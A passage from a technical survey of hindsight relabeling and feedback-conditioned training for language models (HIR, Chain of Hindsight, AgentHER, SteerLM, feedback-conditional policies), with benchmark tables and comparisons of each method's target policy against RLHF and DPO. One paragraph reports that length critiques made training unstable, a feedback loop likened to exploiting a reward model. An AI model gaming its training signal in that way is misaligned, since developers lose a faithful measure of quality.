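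On word sorting, HIR and Final-Answer RL both scored 3.4 per cent, while fine-tuning scored 24.7 per cent. The untrained model sorted only 1.1 per cent of the lists correctly, so at first nearly every sample became an example of a wrong answer. These examples evidently did not help, possibly because labelling an answer wrong rules out one of a few options in a multiple-choice question, but only one of a huge number of possible answers when the model has to write a sorted list.

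The team removed parts of the method on three tasks. One of them, tracking three objects, stayed at 100 per cent throughout. The other two did not:

| | Geometric shapes | Logical deduction, three objects |
|---|---|---|
| HIR | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Without partial answers | 86.1 | 75.0 |
| Without the entropy term | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| Without label smoothing | 84.7 | 23.3 |
| Final-Answer RL, for comparison | 66.7 | 86.7 |

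Label smoothing trains the model to leave some probability for tokens other than the target. Without it, accuracy on logical deduction fell below the untrained model's score of 33.3. Without the entropy term, HIR did worse than Final-Answer RL on both tasks. Using wrong answers therefore helped only when something kept the policy from becoming too certain. HIR requires fewer networks than PPO, but some of its settings still need careful tuning. The ablations did not test the contrastive term.

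### No human preferences

The method that gave this family its name did not learn from human preferences in these experiments. All its feedback came from a script that knew the right answers. In this respect the experiment resembles the later work with GRPO and answer checkers more than it resembles InstructGPT. Zhang and colleagues say that they used a script because human feedback is hard to collect. (Chain of Hindsight, the other early method in this family, does train on human comparisons.)

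Zhang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, a way for HIR to use human preferences. A reward model would score each sampled answer, and the score would become part of the instruction. For example, an answer that scored higher than about three quarters of the training data would be paired with the instruction "give me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data". After training, the prompt would presumably ask for a high rank. This version would no longer be reward-free, although the policy would still learn by supervised training.

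### Writing a new instruction

A label such as "wrong answer" contains much less information than the new goals in HER, which give the exact place where the puck stopped. More recent methods come closer to HER by writing an instruction that describes what the attempt achieved.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, applies hindsight relabeling to instructions with several requirements. Suppose a user asks for three bullet points in French, in under 50 words, and the model writes three French bullet points that come to 70 words. Reinforcement learning that rewards only full compliance gives this answer a reward of 0. The paper's method, hindsight instruction replay, deletes the word limit from the instruction and gives the answer a reward of 1 under the shortened version, while keeping the reward of 0 under the full one. The model therefore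 trains on the same answer as a success under one instruction and a failure under another that differs only in the requirement it missed.

The policy samples six answers to each instruction, and the method replays two that failed. Early in training, it favours answers the model was uncertain about, and later it gives more weight to answers that meet most of the requirements. The team trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and tested each on seven benchmarks. Instruction replay beat SFT, DPO and two versions of ordinary reinforcement learning in 20 of the 21 comparisons. On IFBench, it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 26.2 to 35.8 per cent, while reinforcement learning that rewarded the share of requirements met reached 31.6. Replaying randomly chosen failed answers still gave 33.7, so about half of the lead over reinforcement learning came from replay itself. DPO scored 25.9, but its training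 pairs set GPT-5's answers against Qwen2.5-7B's, so this was not a strong test of DPO.

Kongcheng Zhang and colleagues used rules to check requirements such as length, and a judging model to check matters such as style. They used the same judging model in training and evaluation, which may have inflated the scores of every method trained against it.

### Failed runs by language agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for instance by using websites or software tools. Agents often fail, and developers usually train them only on the successful runs. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find a supplier below a certain price. It checks seven suppliers and picks one that is slightly too expensive. The run fails, but it contains a complete and correct comparison of the suppliers, so it would be a good response to a request for such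 a comparison.

Ding's method discards runs with serious reasoning errors and extracts what each of the others achieved. GPT-4o mini then writes a request that the run would satisfy, and a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks that it does. Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, and tested the trained models on 200 other tasks from it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rates in per cent were:

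| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2 |
| Failed runs with their original goals | 13.9 |
| Failed runs marked as failed | 14.5 |
| Successful runs only | 17.8 |
| AgentHER | 26.5 |

The third row is close to HIR's "wrong answer" instruction, although it lacks HIR's repeated sampling and contrastive loss. Marking the runs as failed added only 0.6 points to the gain from imitating them as if they had succeeded. Ding argues that such a marker discards the useful content of a failed run, which a new goal recovers. However, well-chosen goals account for only part of AgentHER's gain. In another test, giving the failed runs random goals produced a success rate of 20.4 per cent, still above the result for successful runs alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing more examples of an agent at work. All these figures come from one author's preprint.

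AgentHER also uses DPO but, unusually, both examples in a pair contain the same run. The preferred example pairs the run with its new goal, and the dispreferred one pairs it with its original goal. Removing this step lowered the success rate from 26.5 to 24.0 per cent. The standard derivation of DPO does not cover this use, because the term β · log Z(x) cancels only when both answers respond to the same prompt.

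Relabeling can introduce errors if the new goal does not fit the run. Human annotators rejected 2.9 per cent of the goals that AgentHER accepted. When Ding removed the requirement that the judging models be confident, the share of bad goals rose to 15 per cent and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Relabeling all 3,000 runs, including the checks, cost about three dollars. Repeating the full process with failures from the newly trained model brought only small further gains in the success rate, to 27.9 and then 28.2 per cent, and the better agent's failures were harder to relabel.

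### Correcting for the change of instruction

SFT can use a relabelled example directly because it trains the model to imitate a text, whichever instruction produced it. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO need an adjustment because the policy produced the example under a different instruction. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2026) addresses this problem in robot training. A vision-language-action (VLA) model receives camera images and an instruction in words, and outputs movements.

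When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has no training signal. A second model then uses a video of one attempt to identify a task that the robot did accomplish. For example, a robot told to put a green container in a bowl might have put a roll of tape there instead. The second model can also report that the robot accomplished nothing or that the outcome is uncertain. If it identifies a task, it scores every attempt in the group on that task so that the rewards remain comparable.

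An exact correction takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new instruction to its probability under the old one, and multiplies these ratios together for all steps up to the current one. Over a long run this product usually shrinks to nearly zero, and in Xu and colleagues' data its median was about two trillionths. They therefore used only the current step's ratio, whose median was 0.94, which introduced some bias but made updates much more stable. Kongcheng Zhang's team uses the same kind of ratio for each token. On a physical robot arm, relabeling raised the success rate from 0 to 56 per cent within 160 attempts, while GRPO alone reached 22 per cent.

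### Hindsight without training

Other researchers put the relabelled experience into an agent's prompt and leave its parameters unchanged. Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, let the model rewrite the steps of a failed run as well as its goal. In one run, an agent navigating a simulated building failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. The model wrote directions for fetching the star and saved them for later tasks. An agent given 40 such sets of directions reached the goal with 34 of them, and only two of the six failures were due to impossible steps.

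In this environment the method, called ECHO, earned 80 per cent more reward than a basic agent and 42 per cent more than the next best method. But when the agent had to question simulated colleagues, ECHO's accuracy was 4.6 per cent below that of Reflexion, which simply has the model write notes on what went wrong. Ding also adapted ECHO to produce training data for the WebArena comparison above, where it reached 21.6 per cent, against 26.5 for AgentHER. Ding attributes the lower score to rewriting the steps, which can amplify errors in the agent's reasoning.

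In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) have the agent attempt the newly written task from the beginning instead of assuming that the old run solves it. This turned about half of the failed runs into successes. The results go into a written knowledge base that the agent consults on later tasks. The full system improved success rates by 4 to 8 percentage points on three benchmarks, but those figures do not separate the effect of relabeling from that of the search that refines the knowledge base.

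## Training on written feedback: Chain of Hindsight and its successors

Chain of Hindsight applies hindsight relabeling to human comparisons. Each training example contains both answers of a preference pair. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024) present the method as simpler than both RLHF and HIR's three-part loss.

### Two answers in one sequence

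Take a question about neural networks with one preferred and one dispreferred answer. Chain of Hindsight joins the question, both answers and two short phrases of feedback into one text:

| Part | Text | Does the model learn to predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How would you explain neural networks to a child? | No |
| Feedback | A bad answer is: | No |
| Dispreferred answer | Neural networks are used in many industries… | Yes |
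| Feedback | A good answer is: | No |
| Preferred answer | A neural network is like a robot's brain… | Yes |

The model is trained with ordinary next-token prediction and uses the question and feedback phrases only as context. At inference time, the prompt includes a label such as "Good".

Conditional SFT uses the same labels but sees one answer at a time. For a preferred answer y_w and a dispreferred answer y_l, it maximises

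log π(y_w | x, "good") + log π(y_l | x, "bad")

For the sequence in the table, Chain of Hindsight maximises

log π(y_l | x, "bad") + log π(y_w | x, "bad", y_l, "good")

Chain of Hindsight puts the worse answer in the model's context while it learns to predict the better one, so a single example shows how the two differ. With conditional SFT, the model can learn what "good" means only from many separate examples. Hao Liu and colleagues therefore describe HIR as a chain of length one.

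The paper is inconsistent about whether the first answer in the sequence counts towards the loss. Its formula includes every token outside the feedback phrases, as in the table, but its description of training mentions averaging only over the last answer. This matters because a user's prompt contains no earlier answer, so the model has to write a good answer straight after the question. Half of the team's templates put the good answer first, but the model is trained to do this only if the first answer counts.

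The feedback phrases come from 24 templates, such as "a bad summary is" or "you are a helpful assistant", which a program fills in from the preference labels. Nobody wrote comments on the answers, so the "language feedback" contains no more information about them than the original labels did. (Three of the printed templates attach the unfavourable phrase to the preferred answer, presumably by mistake.)

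The two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are often similar, so when both are in one sequence, a model could predict much of the second by copying the first. To discourage this, the team hid a random 0 to 5 per cent of the earlier tokens during training. They also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, as InstructGPT did, for every method they compared.

### Results against RLHF and conditional SFT

The team trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and models from the OPT family. They combined three datasets of human comparisons: WebGPT, HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries from Stiennon's project. Then 75 hired labellers compared the outputs with those of other methods. They judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness, and they could declare a tie. The figures are average percentages for each task, with "CoH" for Chain of Hindsight:

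| Compared with | Summaries: other method preferred | Tie | CoH preferred | Dialogue: other method preferred | Tie | CoH preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 19.9 | 22.6 | 57.5 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 28.2 | 27.9 | 44.0 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 39.4 |
| SFT with an unlikelihood loss | 21.4 | 17.0 | 61.7 | 13.9 | 30.0 | 56.0 |
| Conditional SFT | 29.6 | 28.2 | 42.3 | 22.1 | 41.0 | 36.8 |
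| RLHF with PPO | 30.8 | 24.0 | 45.3 | 23.4 | 39.8 | 36.9 |

(An unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of the tokens in dispreferred answers.)

Chain of Hindsight won every comparison. On summaries, it beat RLHF by 14.5 points and plain SFT by 15.8, which suggests that the RLHF model was hardly better than the SFT model. RLHF improved on SFT much more clearly in InstructGPT, so Chain of Hindsight's RLHF baseline probably understates what RLHF can do, even though Hao Liu and colleagues report that they tuned PPO for the best possible results.

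The comparison with conditional SFT is more informative, because both methods use the same labels and neither involves reinforcement learning. Chain of Hindsight's lead of 12.7 points on summaries is the best evidence that seeing two answers together helps. Varying the feedback phrases contributed little. When labellers compared the full method with a version that used only binary labels, they judged 74.3 per cent of cases a tie, preferred the full method in 15.1 per cent and preferred the simpler version in 10.6 per cent.

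Length may account for part of Chain of Hindsight's lead over RLHF on summaries. It won by 20 points on coverage but only 7 on accuracy, and a longer summary can cover more of a post. Several of its sample summaries in the paper are noticeably longer than those of untrained GPT-J.

The dialogue results rest on weaker measurements. The automatic test measured how often a model gave the higher rating to whichever of two existing dialogues humans had preferred. As with DPO's implicit reward, a model can do well on such a test without writing good answers. For the human test, the team took preferred conversations from the dataset and replaced each of the assistant's replies with one from the tested model, but left the user's messages unchanged. From the second turn on, the user was therefore responding to replies that the tested model had not written, so the test could not show how well a model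 steers a conversation.

Chain of Hindsight does slightly worse than SFT in small models but overtakes it as model size increases, at least on summaries. When asked for a summary, then a better one, then a better one still, the Chain of Hindsight model improved its ROUGE score each time, while the RLHF model did not. One would expect this from training on sequences in which a better answer follows a worse one. The main drawback is that each added answer makes the sequences longer, so training takes more compute.

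### Control tokens and attribute scores

Conditioning on quality can begin during pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds quality labels to the pretraining text. A scoring program rates each sentence or line of code, and the method inserts a "good" control token before those that reach a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. The model learns to predict all the text, including the bad parts, and when used, it generates text following the "good" token.

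Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens for three separate aims: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following Python's style guide. With ordinary pretraining, the model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, as rated by a classifier. Control tokens reduced this to 0.0011. Filtering out the bad text would also remove whatever else the model could have learned from it. The team compared control tokens with filtering and three other methods, using divergence from GPT-3's output as a rough measure of lost ability. Only control tokens were on the frontier for all three aims, meaning that no other method did better on one measure without doing worse on the other, though filtering produced fewer style errors in code.

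Introducing the labels late was less effective. Models pretrained normally and then trained with control tokens on 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens remained more toxic than a model that saw the labels from the start. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better to avoid learning undesirable behaviour than to unlearn it. However, their models were very small, and the programs that labelled the training text also judged the results. Despite the paper's title, these programs were automatic stand-ins for human preferences, much like the metrics that Ramamurthy's team used.

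SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the single label with scores for several attributes, such as helpfulness and humour. People rate a set of answers, and an attribute prediction model learns to reproduce their ratings. This model then scores the answers in larger datasets, and the language model trains on those answers with the scores in its prompt. When the trained model is used, the user or developer puts the desired scores in the prompt. *HelpSteer* (2023) applies the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with a 13-billion-parameter attribute model and a scale from 0 to 4. SteerLM avoids reinforcement learning, but it still relies on the attribute model, which does much the same job as a reward model.

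*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM training also doesn't check whether the model's own answers have the requested scores. A model asked for a helpfulness of 4 could write an answer that deserves a 2, and SFT on existing examples would never correct it. SteerLM 2.0, described in the same paper, therefore samples several answers to each request and uses a KL loss to move the model towards a target distribution. This distribution is derived from the attribute model and gives higher probability to answers that are likely to have the requested scores.

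A related weakness is that most of SteerLM's training answers come from existing datasets, not from the model being trained. The original method includes an optional round of sampling and retraining. In dialogue tests in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from the SFT model and had a very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is. The paper's own method, ALT, stayed about as close to the SFT model as DPO did. The reimplementation differed from the original SteerLM, so the result is only suggestive.

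Researchers are still studying control tokens in pretraining. *Steerable by Design* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model on signals extracted from the replies themselves and compares it with a SteerLM-style baseline.

### The feedback-conditional policy

Templates, control tokens and attribute scores all restrict feedback to a fixed form. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) use free-form critiques instead. They argue that a single score loses too much information. For example, a reviewer might call one answer redundant but correct and another compact but full of typos, and both might receive a score of 0.8.

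Their feedback-conditional policy learns to write an answer given an instruction and the critique that the answer received. Training has two stages:

1. In the offline stage, the starting model answers a set of questions and a reviewer comments on the answers. SFT then maximises log π(y | x, c), where c is the critique, placed before the instruction between two special markers.
2. In the online stage, the model receives a question together with a favourable critique and tries to write an answer that deserves it. The reviewer writes a new critique of the result, and the model trains on the answer with the new critique in place of the requested one.

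Suppose the prompt asks for a "correct and concise" answer, and the model's answer is correct but rambling. The reviewer writes "correct but too long", and the model learns to associate the answer with that description. This is HIR's relabeling step with written feedback in place of "correct" or "wrong".

The team tested the method on mathematics and general reasoning, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, played the reviewer, since human comments are expensive and vary in quality. It also gave each answer a score, which served as the reward for GRPO. The other baseline, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), imitates only correct samples, as Final-Answer RL did in the HIR experiment. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

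| Training | Five mathematics benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| RFT | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| RFT, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The offline stage alone did slightly worse than RFT. With both stages, the method roughly matched the best GRPO result in each column. The leads of 0.3 points are too small to mean much, especially as the ranking changes from one mathematics benchmark to another. Still, reinforcement learning has done particularly well in mathematics, so matching GRPO there is a respectable result for a method that trains only by imitation.

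Luo and colleagues' claim that the method does without scalar rewards and answer checking is less certain. GPT-5-nano saw the reference answer when it judged correctness. For the offline stage, the team discarded questions for which the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each of the rest. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques were favourable enough to use as requests. Preparing the policy's training data therefore depends on scores, although its loss contains none. The comparison may also have put GRPO at a disadvantage, because it received GPT-5-nano's scores instead of the exact answer checks usual in mathematics.

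The model's results are good evidence that it learned what the critiques mean. After the offline stage, it solved 68.5 per cent of the problems in MATH500 when the prompt contained a wholly favourable critique, and 17.1 per cent when the critique called the answer incoherent and incomplete. The untrained model solved 63.8 per cent, so training on bad answers had evidently not prevented the feedback-conditional model from writing good ones on request. A critique that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7 to 74.3 per cent. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model was more accurate, scoring between 76 and 78 per cent, but the critiques hardly affected its score.

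Critiques about length made the online stage unstable. When the prompt requested a concise answer, the model wrote a short one and the reviewer called it concise. Training then made short answers more likely, and answers became shorter with each round. The team had to remove such critiques from the requests, after which answers grew steadily longer, as they do with GRPO. The instability resembles the exploitation of a reward model, although training did not maximise a reward.

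In the team's ablations, accuracy in mathematics was 35.3 per cent with one update for each batch of fresh answers, below GRPO's 38.4. Larger batches of prompts, with four updates each, raised it to 38.7. Replacing the professional-sounding reviews with remarks an ordinary user might make, such as "I am confused", lowered accuracy from 35.3 to 32.8 per cent, still well above the untrained model. This result matters in practice because such remarks are plentiful and cheap to collect. But GPT-5-nano wrote these remarks too, and it had access to the right answer, which a confused user would not have.

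Luo and colleagues call these pilot experiments and their implementation naive. The policy learns only from single exchanges, and they suggest extending training to conversations in which feedback arrives before the next turn. They also propose combining critiques with answer checking by leaving the space between the markers empty when there is no critique.

### Feedback on a first attempt

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of a verbal judgement they keep. The methods range from training with the whole critique in the model's context to DPO and RLHF, which reduce the judgement to a preference or a single number. Keeping more of the critique risks teaching the model to follow critiques indiscriminately, including mistaken ones. Tayal and colleagues add that no theory yet explains when written feedback leads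 to faster learning or a better policy.

Their survey groups together two different uses of a critique. In Luo's method, the critique describes the answer that the model is about to write. In other methods, it describes a first attempt, and the model uses it to write a second. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) draws the same distinction. It classes Chain of Hindsight, HIR and the feedback-conditional policy as methods that treat feedback as a goal, whereas its own method treats feedback as information about whether the model has achieved the goal. The second use suits detailed criticism better, because a comment like "You divided by 4 instead of 2" can help a model correct its first attempt but would be an odd description of the answer we want.

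Much of the 2026 work follows the second approach and keeps the numerical reward. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains models to imitate people, such as characters from novels or students who make mistakes in mathematics. A score alone does not show what was wrong with an imitation, for example that a simulated customer was too polite. In the paper's method, DITTO, the policy writes a draft, and a judging model returns a score and a critique. The policy then writes a second version with the critique in its prompt, and the judge scores that too. GRPO compares all the drafts and second versions in one group, so a second version that scores well becomes more likely even without the critique. A further GRPO term trains the policy to make good use of critiques. After training, the model can be used without feedback.

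On ten simulation tasks, DITTO raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 0.533 to 0.726, while ordinary GRPO reached 0.678. DITTO beat GRPO on every task except literary role play and imitating students' mistakes. In simulated social encounters, GRPO made the model worse at keeping secrets as training went on, and DITTO reduced this side effect. DITTO's update is questionable in one respect, because the policy writes the second version with the critique in view, but the clipped ratio is computed as if that version answered the bare prompt. The published formula does not correct for this change of prompt, unlike the formula Xu and colleagues used for relabelled robot runs.

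According to Sun and colleagues, several related methods differ mainly in how they transfer the improvement to the policy. Experiential RL uses SFT to train the policy on successful second attempts. RL from Text Feedback weights each second attempt by its advantage. Self-distillation policy optimisation trains the policy to match, without seeing the critique, the predictions it makes when it does see it.

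*MulFeRL* (2026) uses critiques when every attempt at a problem fails, which leaves GRPO without a learning signal. A critique can still show where an attempt went wrong. The critique can come from a person, a model that simulates one, or the policy itself.

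## Whether the three families aim at the same model

Given unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect optimisation, most of these methods would each produce one particular policy, which we can call the method's target. Two methods with the same target can produce different models only if at least one of these conditions isn't met.

### The targets side by side

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and DPO share a target, the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β). For hindsight relabeling, the target follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the reference model writes the training answers and a judge calls each one good or bad. Among the good ones, the share of answer y is

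π(y | x, good) = π_ref(y|x) · p(good | x, y) / p(good | x)

Here p(good | x, y) is the probability that the judge calls answer y to prompt x good, and p(good | x) is its average over the reference model's answers to x. A model that learns to write answers after the label "good" approaches this distribution. Luo and colleagues show that this distribution is also the KL-penalised optimum for the reward log p(good | x, y) with β = 1.

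Both targets therefore reweight the reference model, but with different weights. Comparing the weights requires a common scale. Suppose an answer counts as good when the judge prefers it to a standard answer whose reward is zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with reward r is then good with probability p = σ(r), so r is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and exp(r) is the odds.

Take a prompt with three possible answers:

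| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the judge calls it good | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reward (log-odds) | 2.2 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Target of RL and DPO, β = 1 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Target of RL and DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Target of hindsight relabeling | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| The same after a second round on fresh samples | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

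For RL and DPO at β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by the odds of 9, 1 and 1/9 gives 1.8, 0.5 and 0.03, and dividing these by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. For hindsight relabeling, the products are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.03, so answer B remains the most likely, although the judge likes A much better.

This happens because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the chance p of a favourable verdict rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the hindsight weight, p, grows by a tenth, while the RL weight at β = 1, the odds p/(1 − p), grows elevenfold. For poor answers p is small, and the two weights are nearly equal. So hindsight relabeling suppresses bad answers about as strongly as RL does at β = 1, but it hardly separates good answers from excellent ones.

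The contrastive family has no single target either. Azar and colleagues treat RLHF and DPO as special cases of a general objective, which *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* writes as the average of Ψ(p) minus a KL penalty. Here p is the chance of winning a comparison, and Ψ can be any function that never decreases. Setting Ψ(p) to the log-odds of p gives DPO's optimum, but only under the Bradley–Terry model, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) points out. Setting Ψ(p) = p gives IPO, whose target in the example is 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 at β = 1. Setting Ψ(p) = log p gives the hindsight target if every answer faces the same standard opponent.

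The hinge losses in SLiC-HF and RRHF constrain the model even less. If every label favoured answer A over B and B over C, RRHF's ranking term would be zero whether the model gave them probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 or 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 (assuming one-token answers, so that length doesn't matter). The model's final behaviour depends on the SFT term and on when training stops.

The differences shrink when an answer is either right or wrong. If p is always 1 or 0, hindsight relabeling gives all the probability to correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model. Luo and colleagues prove that this policy also maximises a 0-or-1 reward without a KL penalty, though any other policy that is always correct does too.

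### Why repetition acts like a smaller β

In a second round of hindsight relabeling, the policy answers under the label "good" and the judge labels the new answers. Their proportions are now 0.39, 0.54 and 0.07, and selecting the good ones multiplies each proportion by p again. After n complete rounds, each answer is weighted by pⁿ, which equals exp(n · log p). This is the KL-penalised optimum for the reward log p with β equal to 1/n, so two rounds correspond to a β of 0.5. In effect, each round allows the policy to move some distance from the previous policy, and these moves add up. Answer A overtakes B in the second round and has 88 per cent of the probability after the fifth.

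Training longer on the original answers doesn't do this, because the proportions in the data stay the same. The policy needs fresh answers, and someone or something has to judge them.

The online stage of Luo's feedback-conditional policy follows this pattern, and it raised the policy's performance in mathematics to GRPO's level. But if the critiques expressed only correctness, a second round would not change the ideal target. So much of the gain probably came from bringing an imperfectly trained policy closer to its target.

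### What rejected answers add to hindsight relabeling

Suppose the reference model writes 1,000 answers in the proportions of the example. On average, the judge will call 460 of them good (180 copies of A, 250 of B and 30 of C) and 540 bad. The training loss is a sum over the good answers plus a sum over the bad ones, with each answer preceded by its label, "good" or "bad". A network with unlimited capacity can minimize each sum independently. Given the label "good", it will therefore reproduce the proportions of the 460 good answers, which are 39 per cent A, 54 per cent B and 7 per cent C.

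SFT on those 460 answers alone has the same target. With preference pairs, SFT on only the preferred answers also has the same target, since each pair supplies one preferred answer to follow "good". The rejected answers affect only what the model writes when a prompt asks for a bad answer.

Return-conditioned supervised learning, a method from reinforcement learning, is closely related to this one. It trains a policy to predict each action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward that a run earned. The trained policy is then given a high return as the request. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) derive the same formula for the method's target, with the requested return in place of "good". They find that when the aim is a high return, the method is quite similar to imitating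 only the best runs. Poor runs help if the network can generalise from them, for instance by learning how the environment works.

Rejected answers can help a language model in the same way, because the model uses the same parameters for both labels. Korbak's team used this argument against filtering out bad text. An added loss can also connect the two labels. HIR's contrastive term compares an answer's probability under different instructions, so examples of wrong answers affect what the model does when the prompt asks for a correct one.

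Chain of Hindsight instead puts the rejected answer in the context. A user's prompt normally doesn't include a rejected answer, so in ordinary use any benefit from this must also come through the shared parameters. In the human tests on summaries, Chain of Hindsight's lead over conditional SFT was nearly as large as its lead over plain SFT, so the labels alone apparently added little, as the equivalence would suggest.

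The rejected answers contain the information that the hindsight target lacks, but prompting only with "good" leaves it unused. Dividing an answer's probability after "good" by its probability after "bad" gives the odds that the answer is good, up to a constant. Multiplying these odds by the reference probability gives 0.77, 0.21 and 0.01, the target of RL and DPO at β = 1.

### When the assumptions fail

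With finite data and one label per pair, DPO overfits whatever the value of β, and hindsight relabeling overfits differently. If each prompt has only one pair, hindsight relabeling trains the model to give the preferred answer a probability of 1 after "good". DPO's loss requires only that the dispreferred answer's probability go to zero, so the remaining probability may end up on answers outside the pair.

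Labels taken from pairs also depend on which answers are paired. With the rewards in the example, B beats C 90 per cent of the time but beats A only 10 per cent of the time. If the dataset mostly pairs B with C, hindsight relabeling will treat B as an excellent answer. The Bradley–Terry loss accounts for the pairing because it fits the difference between the two answers' rewards.

The hindsight target doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, because a label has a frequency whether or not any set of rewards explains it. Azar and colleagues identify two approximations in RLHF. It replaces comparisons with a separate score for each answer, and it relies on the reward model to score answers unlike its training data. DPO avoids only the second. When preferences form a cycle, RL and DPO may still produce the same policy, but that policy would misrepresent the annotators' preferences.

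Even if the Bradley–Terry model is right, the network may be unable to represent the best policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses DPO as a search for the closest fit to the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. When the fit can't be exact, a different mix of pairs can lead to a different policy, however many labels there are.

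Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method wins in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They score a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO are both optimal | DPO is optimal, RLHF may be worse |
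| Policy cannot | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either may win; they tie if the two networks can represent equivalent functions |

The reward model and the policy may differ in what they can represent. In InstructGPT, for example, the reward model was much smaller than the largest policy. Online DPO, which trains on fresh pairs from the policy, can outperform both RL and standard DPO when the reward model and policy have the same limits. When only the policy is too limited, online DPO cannot always match RL, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the RL objective.

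Answers absent from the dataset are a problem for all the methods. In RLHF, the reward model has to estimate their quality from the answers it was trained on. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), guarantees for DPO require data that cover the answers of every policy under consideration, not just those of a good one. The paper's method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them pessimistically, favouring answers they agree on. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only a single policy's answers, but the proof applies to the simple case where the model can set each answer's probability independently.

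The formula for hindsight relabeling gives no probability to an answer that is absent from the data, because reweighting a probability of zero leaves it at zero. A model can therefore write better answers than those in the data only by generalising. Luo and colleagues hope for this, by analogy with image generators that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training on only more ordinary captions.

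### Lucky outcomes

Conditioning on success can also favor actions that succeed only by luck. In one example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with their parameter set to 0.1, one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while another gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Only the second action can give 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always chooses it and gets 0.1 on average. Conditioning on a return of 0.9 would solve this.

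In another example, no request does. One action gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten but appears in only 10 per cent of the runs in the data. The other gives a reward of 1 one time in ten and appears in the other 90 per cent. Each action accounts for half of the successes, so the conditioned policy picks each half the time and averages a reward of 0.5, while always picking the first action would average 0.9. A second round on fresh samples would raise the first action's probability to 90 per cent, for the same reason that A overtook B.

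Their main theorem says that the policy's average return falls short of the requested return by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where H is the number of steps, ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual outcome, and α is the smallest share of runs, from any starting point, that earned the requested return. The theorem also assumes that the request falls by whatever reward the policy has already earned. With one step, ε at 0.01 and α at 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.12. If only one run in a hundred earned the requested return, the limit rises to 1.02, which guarantees nothing, because a single step can pay at most 1. Requesting an exceptional result is therefore riskier than requesting a common one.

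Long tasks are difficult for return conditioning even when chance plays no part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task of H steps in which the number of runs required grows as 10^(H/2), or about ten billion for 20 steps. The better opening move leads to high returns only if the policy then makes a long series of choices that are rare in the data. Dynamic programming, which estimates the value of individual steps, can combine good steps from different runs. It did much better than return conditioning in simulated mazes, where success depended on such combinations. But return conditioning could do better with only 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen.

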